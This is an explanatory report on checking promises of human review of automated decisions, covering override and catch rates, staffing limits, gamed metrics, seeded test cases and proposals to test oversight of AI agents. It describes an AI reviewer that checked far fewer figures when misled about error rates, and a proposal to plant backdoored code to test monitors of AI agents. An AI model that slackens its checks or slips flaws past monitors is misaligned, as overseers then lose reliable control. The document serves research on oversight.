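# Disclosure and audit measures for checking claims of human review

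## What does a promise of human review claim?

Public bodies and companies use automated systems to recommend who should get a benefit, a job interview, a loan or a medical treatment. Many promise that a person reviews the recommendation before it affects anyone. Disclosure and audit measures let outsiders, such as regulators, courts, journalists and the people affected, check that promise. Some of these measures make an organisation keep or publish facts about its reviewers, and others test the reviewers directly. Such checks are needed because "human review" can mean that a person works through a case and decides it, or only that a person clicks "approve" on an outcome the software has already settled.

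American health insurers offer a typical promise of human review. They pay for certain treatments only if the doctor has obtained their approval in advance, which the industry calls prior authorization. In a June 2025 pledge, *Health plans take action to simplify prior authorization*, the insurers' trade association AHIP affirmed that medical professionals would continue to review every request that a participating plan turns down for clinical reasons. AHIP said its commitments would reach 257 million Americans, according to Medical Economics' *Insurance companies vow to fix prior authorization process again*. In its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS, the federal agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme for older Americans, gives much the same assurance about a pilot programme.

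Shortened to "a clinician reviews every denial", the promise sounds like a single fact. It contains at least five:

- A person was present. A clinician handled the request before the refusal went out.
- That person saw the evidence, meaning the medical record and not only the system's score or summary.
- The clinician had enough time to read it.
- The clinician had the authority to disagree, and could approve the treatment without risking a penalty.
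- The clinician used that authority when the recommendation was wrong.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false, so each needs its own evidence. A staff list can show that an insurer employs doctors. An access log can show that one of them opened the record, but not that the doctor felt free to overrule the software. AHIP's wording commits insurers to the first claim and arguably implies the second, but leaves the other three open. It also covers only refusals on clinical grounds, not, for example, those over missing paperwork.

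### Nominal review and meaningful involvement

In nominal review, or rubber-stamping, a person formally approves an automated output without examining the case. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for software that runs on language models, contrasts "ceremonial" with substantive review. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep up the appearance of control.

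The opposite is meaningful human involvement, in which a person considers the case and has the authority, competence and discretion to change the outcome. Under data protection law, a decision made without such involvement is "solely automated", and special restrictions and safeguards apply when the decision seriously affects someone.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives an example of where human review stops being meaningful in *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its 2026 report on hiring tools. Software scores each job candidate red, amber or green. The hiring manager was trained to look at all the scores, but in practice studies the green candidates, reads some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the red candidates received solely automated decisions, even though the manager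 rejected each of them. The same manager can therefore give some applicants a meaningful review and others only a nominal one within a single hiring process.

For the general rule, the ICO published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making, and the UK GDPR is the country's main data protection law). Under it, a reviewer should:

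- assess the decision at a point where the review can still affect the outcome;
- have the ability to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person, before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should record how the human took part. People who only designed the system or entered the data do not count. The ICO calls its list non-exhaustive. The list sets no minimum time per case and does not cover whether reviewers ever disagree.

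*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, covers working conditions in more detail. The authority opened the text for consultation in March 2025 and published the final guidance on 23 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The consultation text groups its questions under four headings.

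"Human" covers what the reviewer brings that the algorithm lacks. An algorithm may flag a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and a reviewer may notice that the worker had a dentist's appointment. The Dutch authority warns that the decision may still count as solely automated if the reviewer has no room to weigh such facts. "Technology and design" covers what the screen shows, in what order, and whether a red risk score could lead the reviewer to assume guilt before reading anything. "Process" covers timing, workload and the freedom to overrule. The authority holds that less time makes intervention less meaningful, but it doesn't set a number of minutes because the right amount depends on the decision. "Governance" covers written policy, training and monitoring.

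The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, sets a stricter standard. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reserves "meaningful" for active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" for involvement with a tangible good effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm. A reviewer could read every file carefully, have full authority, and still miss most of the system's errors. That reviewer could satisfy the ICO's list but would fail the EDPS's definition. Records of conduct may be enough to show that a reviewer meets the ICO's standard, but showing that one meets the EDPS's requires checking whether the decisions improved.

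The EDPS also adopts four conditions from Sterz and colleagues (2024). The reviewer needs a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, real agency to override, and "fitting intentions", meaning a commitment to reducing risk for the people affected. Intentions are the hardest to check from outside, because logs don't record what a reviewer was trying to achieve.

### Why review becomes nominal

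Much of the EDPS paper disputes assumptions that make a human reviewer look like a safeguard, including the assumption that a machine's recommendation does not affect the reviewer's judgment. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, affects experts too. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Explaining the recommendation does not reliably help. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, also cited by the EDPS, wrong recommendations with simple explanations made the clinicians' treatment choices less accurate.

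The order of review also matters, because people anchor on whatever they see first. Reviewers rely less on the machine's answer when they must commit to their own before seeing it. But *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), summarising a 2021 experiment, notes that people trust and prefer designs that do not require this. An organisation that asks its staff which design they like may end up with one that encourages rubber-stamping.

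A promise of human review also assumes that people can do the job, which is disputed. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that companies install automation because it outperforms the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working, which she called an impossible task. The legal and policy scholar Ben Green later compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people work with computers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports his finding that people generally could not perform the functions the policies gave them.

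Reviewers can get worse at checking with long practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. According to the paper, reviewers also lose the skills they need for checking once the system does most of the work. It is a position paper about AI agents (software that carries out multi-step tasks), and part of its evidence comes from programmers, so it applies plausibly but indirectly to a benefits office or an insurer.

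A promise of human review also implies that reviewers have the authority to overrule the system, which they often hold only on paper. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers could overrule it but rarely did. According to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, little training and unclear instructions, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The Dutch authority adds that the handbook said the system recorded every change, and that a trainer warned advisers the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. This is a problem for anyone who wants to verify human review, because the log of overrides that an outsider would ask for helped deter advisers from overriding the algorithm. The Dutch authority also concludes that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question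 an algorithm.

Incentives can have the same effect without any prohibition. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for validating the notices. The EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call the general result an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do it.

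### Four arrangements that share one name

An organisation that advertises human review may have any of four arrangements in mind.

The most demanding promise is that a person approves every case before the decision takes effect. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call this person a "gate" because the process cannot produce a decision without them. They contrast this with a "switch", a person who can stop or change a process that otherwise runs by itself. The terms describe the reviewer's position in the process, not their diligence. A mandatory sign-off is still a gate when it becomes routine, so a process can have a human gate at every decision and provide only nominal review.

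Under exception handling, the software decides ordinary cases and passes unusual ones to a person. This works only if the software can recognise an unusual case. The EDPS doubts that it can, because systems often cannot gauge their own limits. Even a system that registers high uncertainty may have no mechanism for passing the case to a person. As a result, people with the most unusual circumstances, who most need a human reviewer, may never get one.

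Sampling means a person checks a subset of decisions. The EDPS accepts it as practical where volumes are high, but notes that it usually happens after the decisions have taken effect and that errors outside the sample can go unnoticed. The ICO does not consider ad hoc spot-checks meaningful human involvement, because no person was involved in the unchecked decisions.

With confirmation afterwards, the human reviewer comes in even later, either in a periodic audit or when someone complains. A complaint may help the person who makes it, but the ICO still treats a bank's automatic decisions on credit limits as lacking meaningful human involvement if a human looks at a case only when the customer challenges it. Baum and Laux note that an audit of past decisions can improve later ones but comes too late for the decisions under review.

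*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a trade-off between checking each case and supervising from above. Checking each case gives the strongest control but the slowest service, and it degrades into rubber-stamping as volume grows. Supervision from above copes with volume, but supervisors notice harm to individuals late. Organisations also mix arrangements. The American insurers promise that a person will review clinical refusals before they are issued, and in the same pledge they aim to answer at least 80 percent of electronic approvals in real time in 2027, which leaves little room for human review of those approvals.

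### What an outsider can see

A patient usually learns of a refusal from a letter, which may have a doctor's name on it. The letter looks the same whether or not the doctor read the file, and it rarely describes how the case was reviewed. The organisation's own logs hold the evidence that could distinguish real from nominal review, such as which documents the reviewer opened, for how long, and what changed as a result.

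The organisation itself may not know whether its human review is meaningful. Most of the employers that the ICO examined for its recruitment report believed that their tools only supported human decisions. The evidence the ICO saw indicated that these employers were in practice making solely automated decisions, and they could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores. The Dutch data protection authority made a related criticism of the tax administration, the Belastingdienst. It said that after the administration's systems selected a case, either meaningful human intervention did not always follow or the administration could not yet demonstrate that it did, and it is hard to tell from outside which of these is true.

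A statement that humans review outputs therefore proves little on its own. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists what a checker should verify instead, including how often reviewers reject or correct outputs, why they do so, how much time they spend, and what training they have. It also cautions that a high correction rate is not good in itself, and that someone has to read cases as well as the numbers.

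Four kinds of measure are meant to supply such evidence. Published figures show how long reviewers spend on each case, what share of automated recommendations they change or reject (the override rate), and the number of reviewers. Algorithm registers are public lists of the automated systems that an organisation or government uses, with standard information on each. Legal duties require organisations to keep records of review, or to involve people more closely as the stakes rise. Direct tests examine the reviewers themselves, for instance by placing cases with a known error (seeded cases) among the real ones to see whether reviewers notice.

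## What can review times, override rates and staffing figures show?

Review times and staffing figures help show whether anyone had time to read the file. Override rates help show whether reviewers can disagree with a recommendation, and whether they ever do. The affected person most wants to know whether a reviewer would have noticed a wrong recommendation. This depends on the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers notice, which an organisation can't calculate from its logs.

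| Figure | Formula | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | recommendations changed or rejected ÷ recommendations reviewed | Reviewers are able to disagree and sometimes do | Whether they disagree in the right cases |
| Catch rate | wrong recommendations corrected ÷ all wrong recommendations | Review removes errors | How many sound cases reviewers spoil |
| False-override rate | sound recommendations changed ÷ all sound recommendations | Review adds errors of its own | How many of the system's errors get through |
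| Staffing ceiling | reviewers × reviewing hours each ÷ cases | Average review time cannot be higher than this | How reviewers divided their time |
| Review time | time of decision − time the reviewer opened the case, less idle time | A very short time rules out reading the file | Whether a long time went on reading |

### Why an override rate needs an error rate

The override rate adds together two very different acts, correcting errors and spoiling sound cases:

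override rate = (error rate × catch rate) + ((1 − error rate) × false-override rate)

Suppose a system decides 10,000 cases a month and gets 5% of them, or 500, wrong. Reviewer A, who may stand for a whole team, corrects 60% of the errors and changes 1% of the correct decisions, for a total of 395 overrides. Reviewer B reads nothing and also overrides 395 cases, chosen at random.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | No review |
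|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 395 | 395 | 0 |
| Override rate | 3.95% | 3.95% | 0% |
| Errors corrected | 300 | about 20 | 0 |
| Catch rate | 60% | about 4% | 0% |
| Sound cases spoiled | 95 | about 375 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 295 | about 855 | 500 |

Both reviewers report an override rate of 3.95%. The last row assumes yes-or-no outcomes, so changing a sound decision makes it wrong. On that assumption, having Reviewer B is worse than having no reviewer.

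Signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues apply to monitoring AI systems, separates catching errors from overriding correct recommendations. Its measure of sensitivity, d′, is z(catch rate) − z(false-override rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations. Reviewer A scores about 2.6 and Reviewer B scores zero. A high catch rate doesn't guarantee a good score. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI systems that oversee other AI systems, gives the example of an overseer that rejects 99% of errors but also 58% of correct recommendations. That overseer scores about 2.1, below Reviewer A, and would override some 6,000 of the 10,000 cases.

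Comparing published rates also requires checking how each paper defines its terms. *Beyond Accuracy* uses "hit" to mean rejecting an error, while *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses it to mean accepting correct advice.

If outsiders know a system's error rate, they can use the override rate to limit how many errors reviewers could have caught. Each corrected error requires an override, so the share of errors caught is at most the override rate divided by the error rate. If reviewers override 0.5% of recommendations from a system that is wrong 5% of the time, they catch at most one error in ten. In the extreme case, according to Ghanem (2026) in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. This conclusion requires enough cases. At a 5% error rate, there is a 36% chance that a reviewer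 who has seen only 20 cases has encountered no errors. After 200 cases, the reviewer should have encountered about ten, so a record of no overrides is hard to excuse.

A low override rate is ambiguous without the algorithm's error rate. Advisers in the Polish job centres changed fewer than 1% of the algorithm's categorisations, which would be unremarkable if the algorithm were almost always right. The evidence that the low rate was notable came from the advisers' working conditions.

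Changes in the override rate over time are ambiguous too. If the system's error rate falls from 5% to 1% and Reviewer A works as before, the override rate drops from 3.95% to 1.59%, and a reader of the published figures might conclude that Reviewer A had stopped trying. A high rate isn't reassuring either. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) treats a system that needs frequent human intervention as deficient and unfit for use until someone fixes it.

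The word "override" also needs a definition. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording work shared by people and AI agents, distinguishes edits that keep the underlying decision from edits that replace it. In its example, a reviewer adds missing policy detail to an insurer's coverage explanation without changing the coverage decision. An organisation that counts such edits as overrides can report a substantial override rate even if its reviewers never changed an outcome. The protocol also lets reviewers abstain or escalate, and an organisation that publishes a rate should state how it counts those cases.

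To learn the error rate, someone has to decide a sample of cases again, including cases where the reviewer agreed with the machine. The EDPS checklist gives 10% of decision logs as an example sampling rate. In the example above, that means 1,000 cases, of which about 50 would contain a wrong recommendation. With 50 errors, the estimate of Reviewer A's catch rate would be 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points, which is easily precise enough to tell A from B. But at ten minutes a case, the second review would take 167 hours.

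Auditors can get part of the answer with less work by checking only the overrides. About 76% of Reviewer A's overrides were justified, against 5% of Reviewer B's, and a sample of 50 would show this difference. But a reviewer who overrides ten glaring errors a month and approves everything else would score 100% on that check, so checking overrides can't replace sampling the agreements.

### The ceiling that staffing sets

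Auditors can use staffing figures to check claimed review times without a log. Suppose an organisation says its reviewers spend ten minutes on each of its 10,000 monthly cases, or about 1,667 hours a month. If a full-time reviewer has 120 hours a month for reviewing after meetings, training and leave, the work needs 14 people. With only two reviewers, the organisation has 240 hours a month, so its reviews cannot average more than about 86 seconds a case.

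The ceiling applies only to the average. Two reviewers could still spend ten minutes on each of 1,440 cases and no time on the other 8,560. The ceiling also depends on an honest count of hours. Doctors who review between appointments and managers who appear on the rota for emergencies inflate the headcount without adding much reading time. The EDPS checklist includes several items that would make the count more reliable: a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and compulsory breaks for people who make high-stakes or distressing decisions. It also recommends that more than one person independently check decisions with serious effects. With 14 reviewers, having two people read every case would reduce the average time available from ten minutes to five for each reader.

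The number of reviewers an organisation needs depends partly on how good they are, which planners may assume rather than measure. *READY or Not* (2026) presents a method for deciding when a company can rely on AI agents, in which the company declares the success rate of human review. Lowering the assumed rate from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to a person by 23 percentage points. At 80%, 311 of the 496 deployment policies examined sent every case to review. A staffing plan based on an untested 90% rate could therefore provide far too few reviewers.

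### What review times measure

Logs can show how long reviewers spent reading only if they record reading time, and often they record something else. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by AI agents to open-source projects, covering 11,429 reviews. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours between each reviewer's earlier and later reviews. This increase alone doesn't show that the reviewers became more careful, because the interval can include time before they started reading.

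Other figures suggest that review became less thorough. Approvals of agents' code rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviewers' experience to the last. Yu and colleagues conclude that changes probably waited longer in a queue and then got less active inspection. They can't rule out that the agents' code had improved, because they had no direct measure of its quality. However, the reviewers who became more approving were also the ones whose comments fell most, and approvals of code written by people in the same projects did not rise over the period. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when they were short of time.

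Review times can be misleading even when the clock starts as the reviewer opens the case. If a reviewer opens a file and leaves for an hour, the system logs an hour of review. If that happens in 1% of cases, it adds 36 seconds to the mean. Batch approval distorts timings in either direction. When a reviewer spends a minute on 60 cases and approves them all with one click, one system may log a second for each case and another may log a full minute for each. Some averages are so low that these errors do not matter, such as the 1.2 seconds per case that journalists reported for doctors at the American insurer Cigna.

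Short review times are also hard to interpret because easy cases can legitimately be decided quickly. A claim with a missing signature may take ten seconds, while a disputed diagnosis may take half an hour. Suppose reviewers spend ten seconds on each of 9,000 cases and 15 minutes on each of the other 1,000. The mean is 99 seconds and the median is ten. The median better describes the review a typical applicant received, and cases left open on idle screens barely change it. But it can't show whether the 9,000 cases were easy. To judge that, an outsider needs the full distribution of review times, broken down by file length, outcome, and whether the reviewer agreed with the machine. If refusals cluster at ten seconds even when the medical files are long, the reviewers didn't read those files.

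Reviews with the same mean time can also catch different shares of errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an existing error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. At Lijo's illustrative value of five minutes for κ, ten minutes of checking finds 86% of errors and 86 seconds finds 25%. Two reviewers who spread their 240 hours evenly, at 86 seconds a case, would therefore catch 25% of the errors. If they instead gave ten minutes each to 1,440 randomly chosen cases and skipped the rest, they would catch about 12%, with the same mean time per case. This ranking depends on the model's assumption that reviewers can find errors from the first second. Reviewers who need two minutes to find their way around a file would catch nothing in 86 seconds and would do better to spend longer on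 fewer cases.

Lijo's experiment suggests that uneven checking is possible, though it tested an AI reviewer, not a person. The AI checked drafts against company filings, and it tended to check either everything or nothing instead of adjusting its effort gradually. When Lijo told it that the error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when it had the true rate.

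An organisation could fairly argue that its review times have fallen because its software has improved, not because its reviewers have become careless. In Lijo's model, a tenfold fall in the system's error rate cuts the time a well-informed checker should spend by about 11 minutes, and below a certain error rate checking is no longer worthwhile. But under the ICO's draft guidance, a reviewer should consider the data behind every decision about a person. If a reviewer stops reading that data, the decision may still be solely automated, even when skipping the check is efficient.

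Long review times are even weaker evidence of effective review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident in their checking but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a fault. Their logs would have shown real work despite the missed defects.

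### How organisations can game the figures

Each of these figures is easy to improve without improving the review, especially once a regulator or a manager sets a target for it.

An override quota is the crudest case. Reviewers who must override 4% of recommendations can do what Reviewer B did, save their overrides for cases where nobody will object, or log trivial edits as changes. A cap on overrides, or a dashboard that singles out people who override often, discourages the corrections that review is meant to produce. The Polish job centres had this problem without a formal quota.

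A forced delay can raise review times without making reviews more careful. If the software disables the "approve" button for 60 seconds, reviewers can look at something else while they wait, and the median review time still rises to about a minute. The delay's effect is visible in the full distribution of times, because decisions cluster just after the button unlocks. Reviewers can also inflate recorded times by keeping many cases open at once, since the timer on every open case runs while they work on one.

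An organisation can also make its figures look better by choosing which cases to count. Adding thousands of trivial cases to the reviewed pool shortens the average review time for a reason that looks innocent. If the organisation leaves out cases that bypass review altogether, the remaining figures appear to describe the whole process.

Combined figures are harder to falsify than single ones, because a false figure has to be consistent with a true one that somebody else holds. The most useful check on review times is to add them up and compare the total with the hours on the payroll. If two reviewers had 240 working hours between them in a month but logged ten minutes on each of 10,000 cases, their logged time would total 1,667 hours. A forced delay of three minutes per case would fail the same check, since it would take 500 hours, but a delay of 60 seconds would take only 167 hours and pass.

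Override rates are best paired with an independent second review of a random sample of both overrides and agreements. A team can still fake its override rate by changing decisions at random, but the second review will find correct recommendations that were wrongly overridden. Human audits could also borrow a measure from *Beyond Accuracy*, which counts a "right-reason hit" only when the overseer names the criterion that the recommendation broke. A reviewer who overrides at random will seldom manage this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, that organisations audit a sample of agreements, and that overrides not count against a reviewer's productivity. Reviewers may copy and paste their reasons, so requiring them is worth little without the audit. Removing the productivity penalty is probably more important,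 since it changes what reviewers do as well as what they record.

Yu and colleagues suggest flagging long runs of approvals by one reviewer for a second inspection, and showing reviewers their own approval trend next to data on defects found later. Without the defect data, reviewers learn to avoid being flagged by breaking up their runs of approvals.

### Proposed sets of metrics

Several proposals from 2026 combine these figures. One is the checklist that the EDPS published in May for the EU's own institutions. It recommends performance indicators such as the error detection rate and the override frequency, with regular reports to management. The EDPS also asks institutions to record how often reviewers disagree with one another, and to include both favourable and unfavourable outcomes in log samples so that auditors don't examine only refusals. The checklist's weakness is that it uses average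 reaction time, the timing statistic that idle screens distort most. The EDPS describes the checklist as a self-assessment tool, not a formal test of compliance, and doesn't require institutions to publish the results.

Ghanem pairs each condition for effective review with an indicator that would show its absence. For time, Ghanem uses the length of the queue and the median review time compared with the time available for the decision. For vigilance, Ghanem compares the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, which was missing from the calculation above. For independence of judgment, Ghanem uses the proportion of decisions in which the reviewer recorded a view before seeing the machine's, and how often the two views differed. These last two figures are hard to produce by accident, because a reviewer who rubber-stamps has no earlier view to record. Ghanem wrote for software security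 and leaves each organisation to set its own thresholds.

The working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) would have a bank state how independently each of its AI agents operates. Its lead author is a former acting head of the American regulator of national banks. A bank that claims a person approves every material action would have to support the claim with the distribution of approval times and the rates at which reviewers edit or reject proposals. If the logs show that reviewers accept proposals reflexively, the agent would move to a more autonomous category, whatever the software's settings require, and the bank could no longer describe it as under case-by-case human approval.

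That is a sensible use of the figures, but it requires a threshold separating reflexive from careful approval, and nobody has established one. Hsu and colleagues say it is still an open question which patterns in approval logs show careful review and how the minimum should vary between fields. They also want workers protected from punitive use of the logs. In their scheme, the first level of assurance relies on the bank's own documents and the next on the bank's own tests. An independent assessor runs the tests only at the highest level.

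### A company that published its figures

Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, has voluntarily published such figures for its programming tool, Claude Code. By default, the tool used to ask permission before running a command, which made each user a reviewer of its actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the tool presented.

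The contrast shows that users were willing to disagree with the tool, but not that they were careless with the commands. Most commands are probably safe, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic concedes that most requests were likely routine, but thinks a 97% approval rate suggests many users were clicking by reflex. That rate also covers only the requests people saw, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests entirely.

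An earlier Anthropic study, reported by The Decoder, found that new users let the tool work without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted the tool more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interpreted this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something looked wrong. Judged by approval figures alone, the experienced users would have looked simply inattentive.

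To measure the catch rate, Anthropic needed to know which commands were dangerous, so it had a research vendor place one in each test session. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 refused the dangerous command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in a low human score, because it published the result to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command could not damage anything of their own.

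## How can an auditor test whether reviewers really check?

Anthropic could measure a catch rate because its vendor had planted the dangerous commands. An auditor of an insurer or a benefits office can likewise plant test cases, called seeded cases, among the real ones. The auditor can also have someone decide a sample of cases again, have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, or compare the documents reviewers opened with the decisions they made. Seeded cases are the most direct test, and airports have used them on a large scale for years.

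### False weapons in airport X-rays

Airport security officers search X-ray images of bags for weapons, but real bombs and guns almost never appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that regulations in many countries require it. It also helps identify officers who miss too many threats.

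The largest set of results comes from one European airport. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software there added a false item to 2.9% of bags. An officer who suspected a weapon pressed a button, and the screen immediately showed whether the item was false. If it was, the officer had to examine the bag again without it, in case the bag also held something real. Over four years the software recorded 1,199,838 hits and misses by 728 officers.

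The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, which let the researchers check whether the false images measured anything useful. In 1,184 of these covert tests, officers found 79% of the items. Officers who scored one standard deviation higher on the false images had almost 50% higher odds of finding a real item. But officers found a larger share of the false items than of the real ones, so someone who spots 90% of false weapons will probably spot fewer than 90% of real ones. The scores are better for comparing officers, or the same officers over time, than for estimating how many real items officers miss.

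The records include the time of each false image, so they can also show when attention fades. *Science Security* (2018), the newsletter of the Swiss research centre CASRA, describes a study of such data in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, then fell faster as the shift went on.

### Seeding an office's caseload

An auditor could adapt the method to written cases like this:

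1. Collect errors the system has really made, for instance from successful appeals, and build fictitious cases around them.
2. Build similar cases in which the recommendation is right, so that a reviewer who overrides at random doesn't score well.
3. Release both into the ordinary queue at a low rate, in the usual format and at unpredictable times.
4. Record each decision and the reason for it, and block the decision before any letter or payment goes out.
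5. Report the catch rate on the wrong recommendations next to the false-override rate on the sound ones.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports a test of this kind on doctors. Over nine months, a hospital slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the routine work of 14 radiologists, who missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 images in one sitting, knowing that it was a study, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work were found by all six.

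Evans and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how rarely cancer appeared in the routine images. People miss a larger share of what they seldom see, and cancer appeared in about 1% of the routine images, even with the added cases, compared with half of the images in the study session. The radiologists were reading images rather than approving a machine's decisions, so the gap may differ in size in a benefits office. If the effect does occur there, reviewers will miss a larger share of a system's errors as the system improves and errors become rarer. An auditor who announces an exam and fills it with mistakes will also make reviewers look better at catching errors than they are. *Blind testing in firearms* similarly notes that forensic analysts usually know when they are taking a proficiency test and may behave differently because of it.

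The known figures are worse for people who check text written by AI. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the errors planted in the messages, and did about as badly on missing information as on false statements.

### The ICO's toolkit and the proposals for AI agents

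The British regulator has a checklist for auditing human review, but direct testing plays only a small part in it. ICO's *Human review*, a page of its AI audit toolkit, expects organisations to:

- keep a log of when reviewers override the system, with reasons;
- document how they test the system, including the sampling method, the sample size, the target accuracy and the tolerated error rate;
- give reviewers a manageable caseload, suitable qualifications and enough independence to influence senior managers;
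- check that outsourced reviews happen at the right stage and as instructed;
- have a way to re-review or overturn decisions, for example if one reviewer has gone "rogue".

An organisation could satisfy most of this with documents and still not know its catch rate. The closest item to a seeded case is "mystery shopping", which the ICO lists as an option to consider, not as an expectation. In these exercises, "deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI". Taken literally, this tests whether a reviewer who has objected will stand firm under pressure. It would never catch a reviewer who approves everything, because the test starts only after the reviewer disagrees. An auditor looking for nominal review would have to plant the misleading information before the reviewer decides.

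The bank proposal by Hsu and colleagues describes habituation testing, a way to test people who approve the actions of AI agents. From time to time the bank inserts a request that is harmless but materially wrong, records whether the reviewer notices, and blocks the action before it takes effect. In one of the draft's examples, an agent gathers the documents for a loan application and pauses for human approval before each entry it makes in the bank's systems. The bank might test the reviewer with a proposed entry for an income that doesn't match the applicant's payslip. If the reviewer approves it, the miss counts against the bank's claim that people check every material action. The draft has no results yet, and it leaves open whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work. They might not, since a request chosen to be harmless may not look like one that does damage.

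In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research propose testing the companies that build the most advanced AI with seeded flaws. These companies use AI agents for much of their own research, while other AI systems monitor the agents and pass suspicious activity to people. The researchers would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and report the share that gets past both the monitors and the people. They cite airports and clinical laboratories as precedents. American laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but does not disclose, or face sanctions.

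An auditor could learn little about the human reviewers from a combined miss rate, however. The authors estimate that these reviewers see less than 0.01% of agent activity, so whether a planted flaw was caught would nearly always depend on the automated monitors. To test the reviewers, an auditor would have to put flaws directly into their queue. The paper separately proposes a test closer to this for major decisions, in which the responsible managers would receive deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents, for example to start a large training run, and the test would measure how many they override. Apollo has tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI in this way, but Pistillo and colleagues report that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people behind them. Anthropic's figure of 13.6% came from paid testers of a coding tool, not from its own safety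 reviewers.

### Tests that use real cases

Seeded cases test only whether reviewers catch the kinds of error the auditor thought of. A second review of real decisions can find errors nobody anticipated, provided the second reviewer doesn't simply defer to the first. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a procedure for this at the Houston Forensic Science Center. Normally, a second examiner checks a comparison of bullets or cartridge cases with the first examiner's notes and conclusion in view. In a "blind verification", managers hide the notes and conclusion from the second examiner, then compare the two examiners' conclusions.

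An auditor of automated decisions should also hide the machine's recommendation from the second reviewer. Where the second reviewer disagrees with the original decision, a third person has to settle who was right, because the second reviewer makes mistakes too. If 300 randomly chosen approvals contain no error, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all approvals are wrong. But this doesn't show that anyone checked them, because the original reviewer may have accepted accurate software recommendations in all 300 cases without looking.

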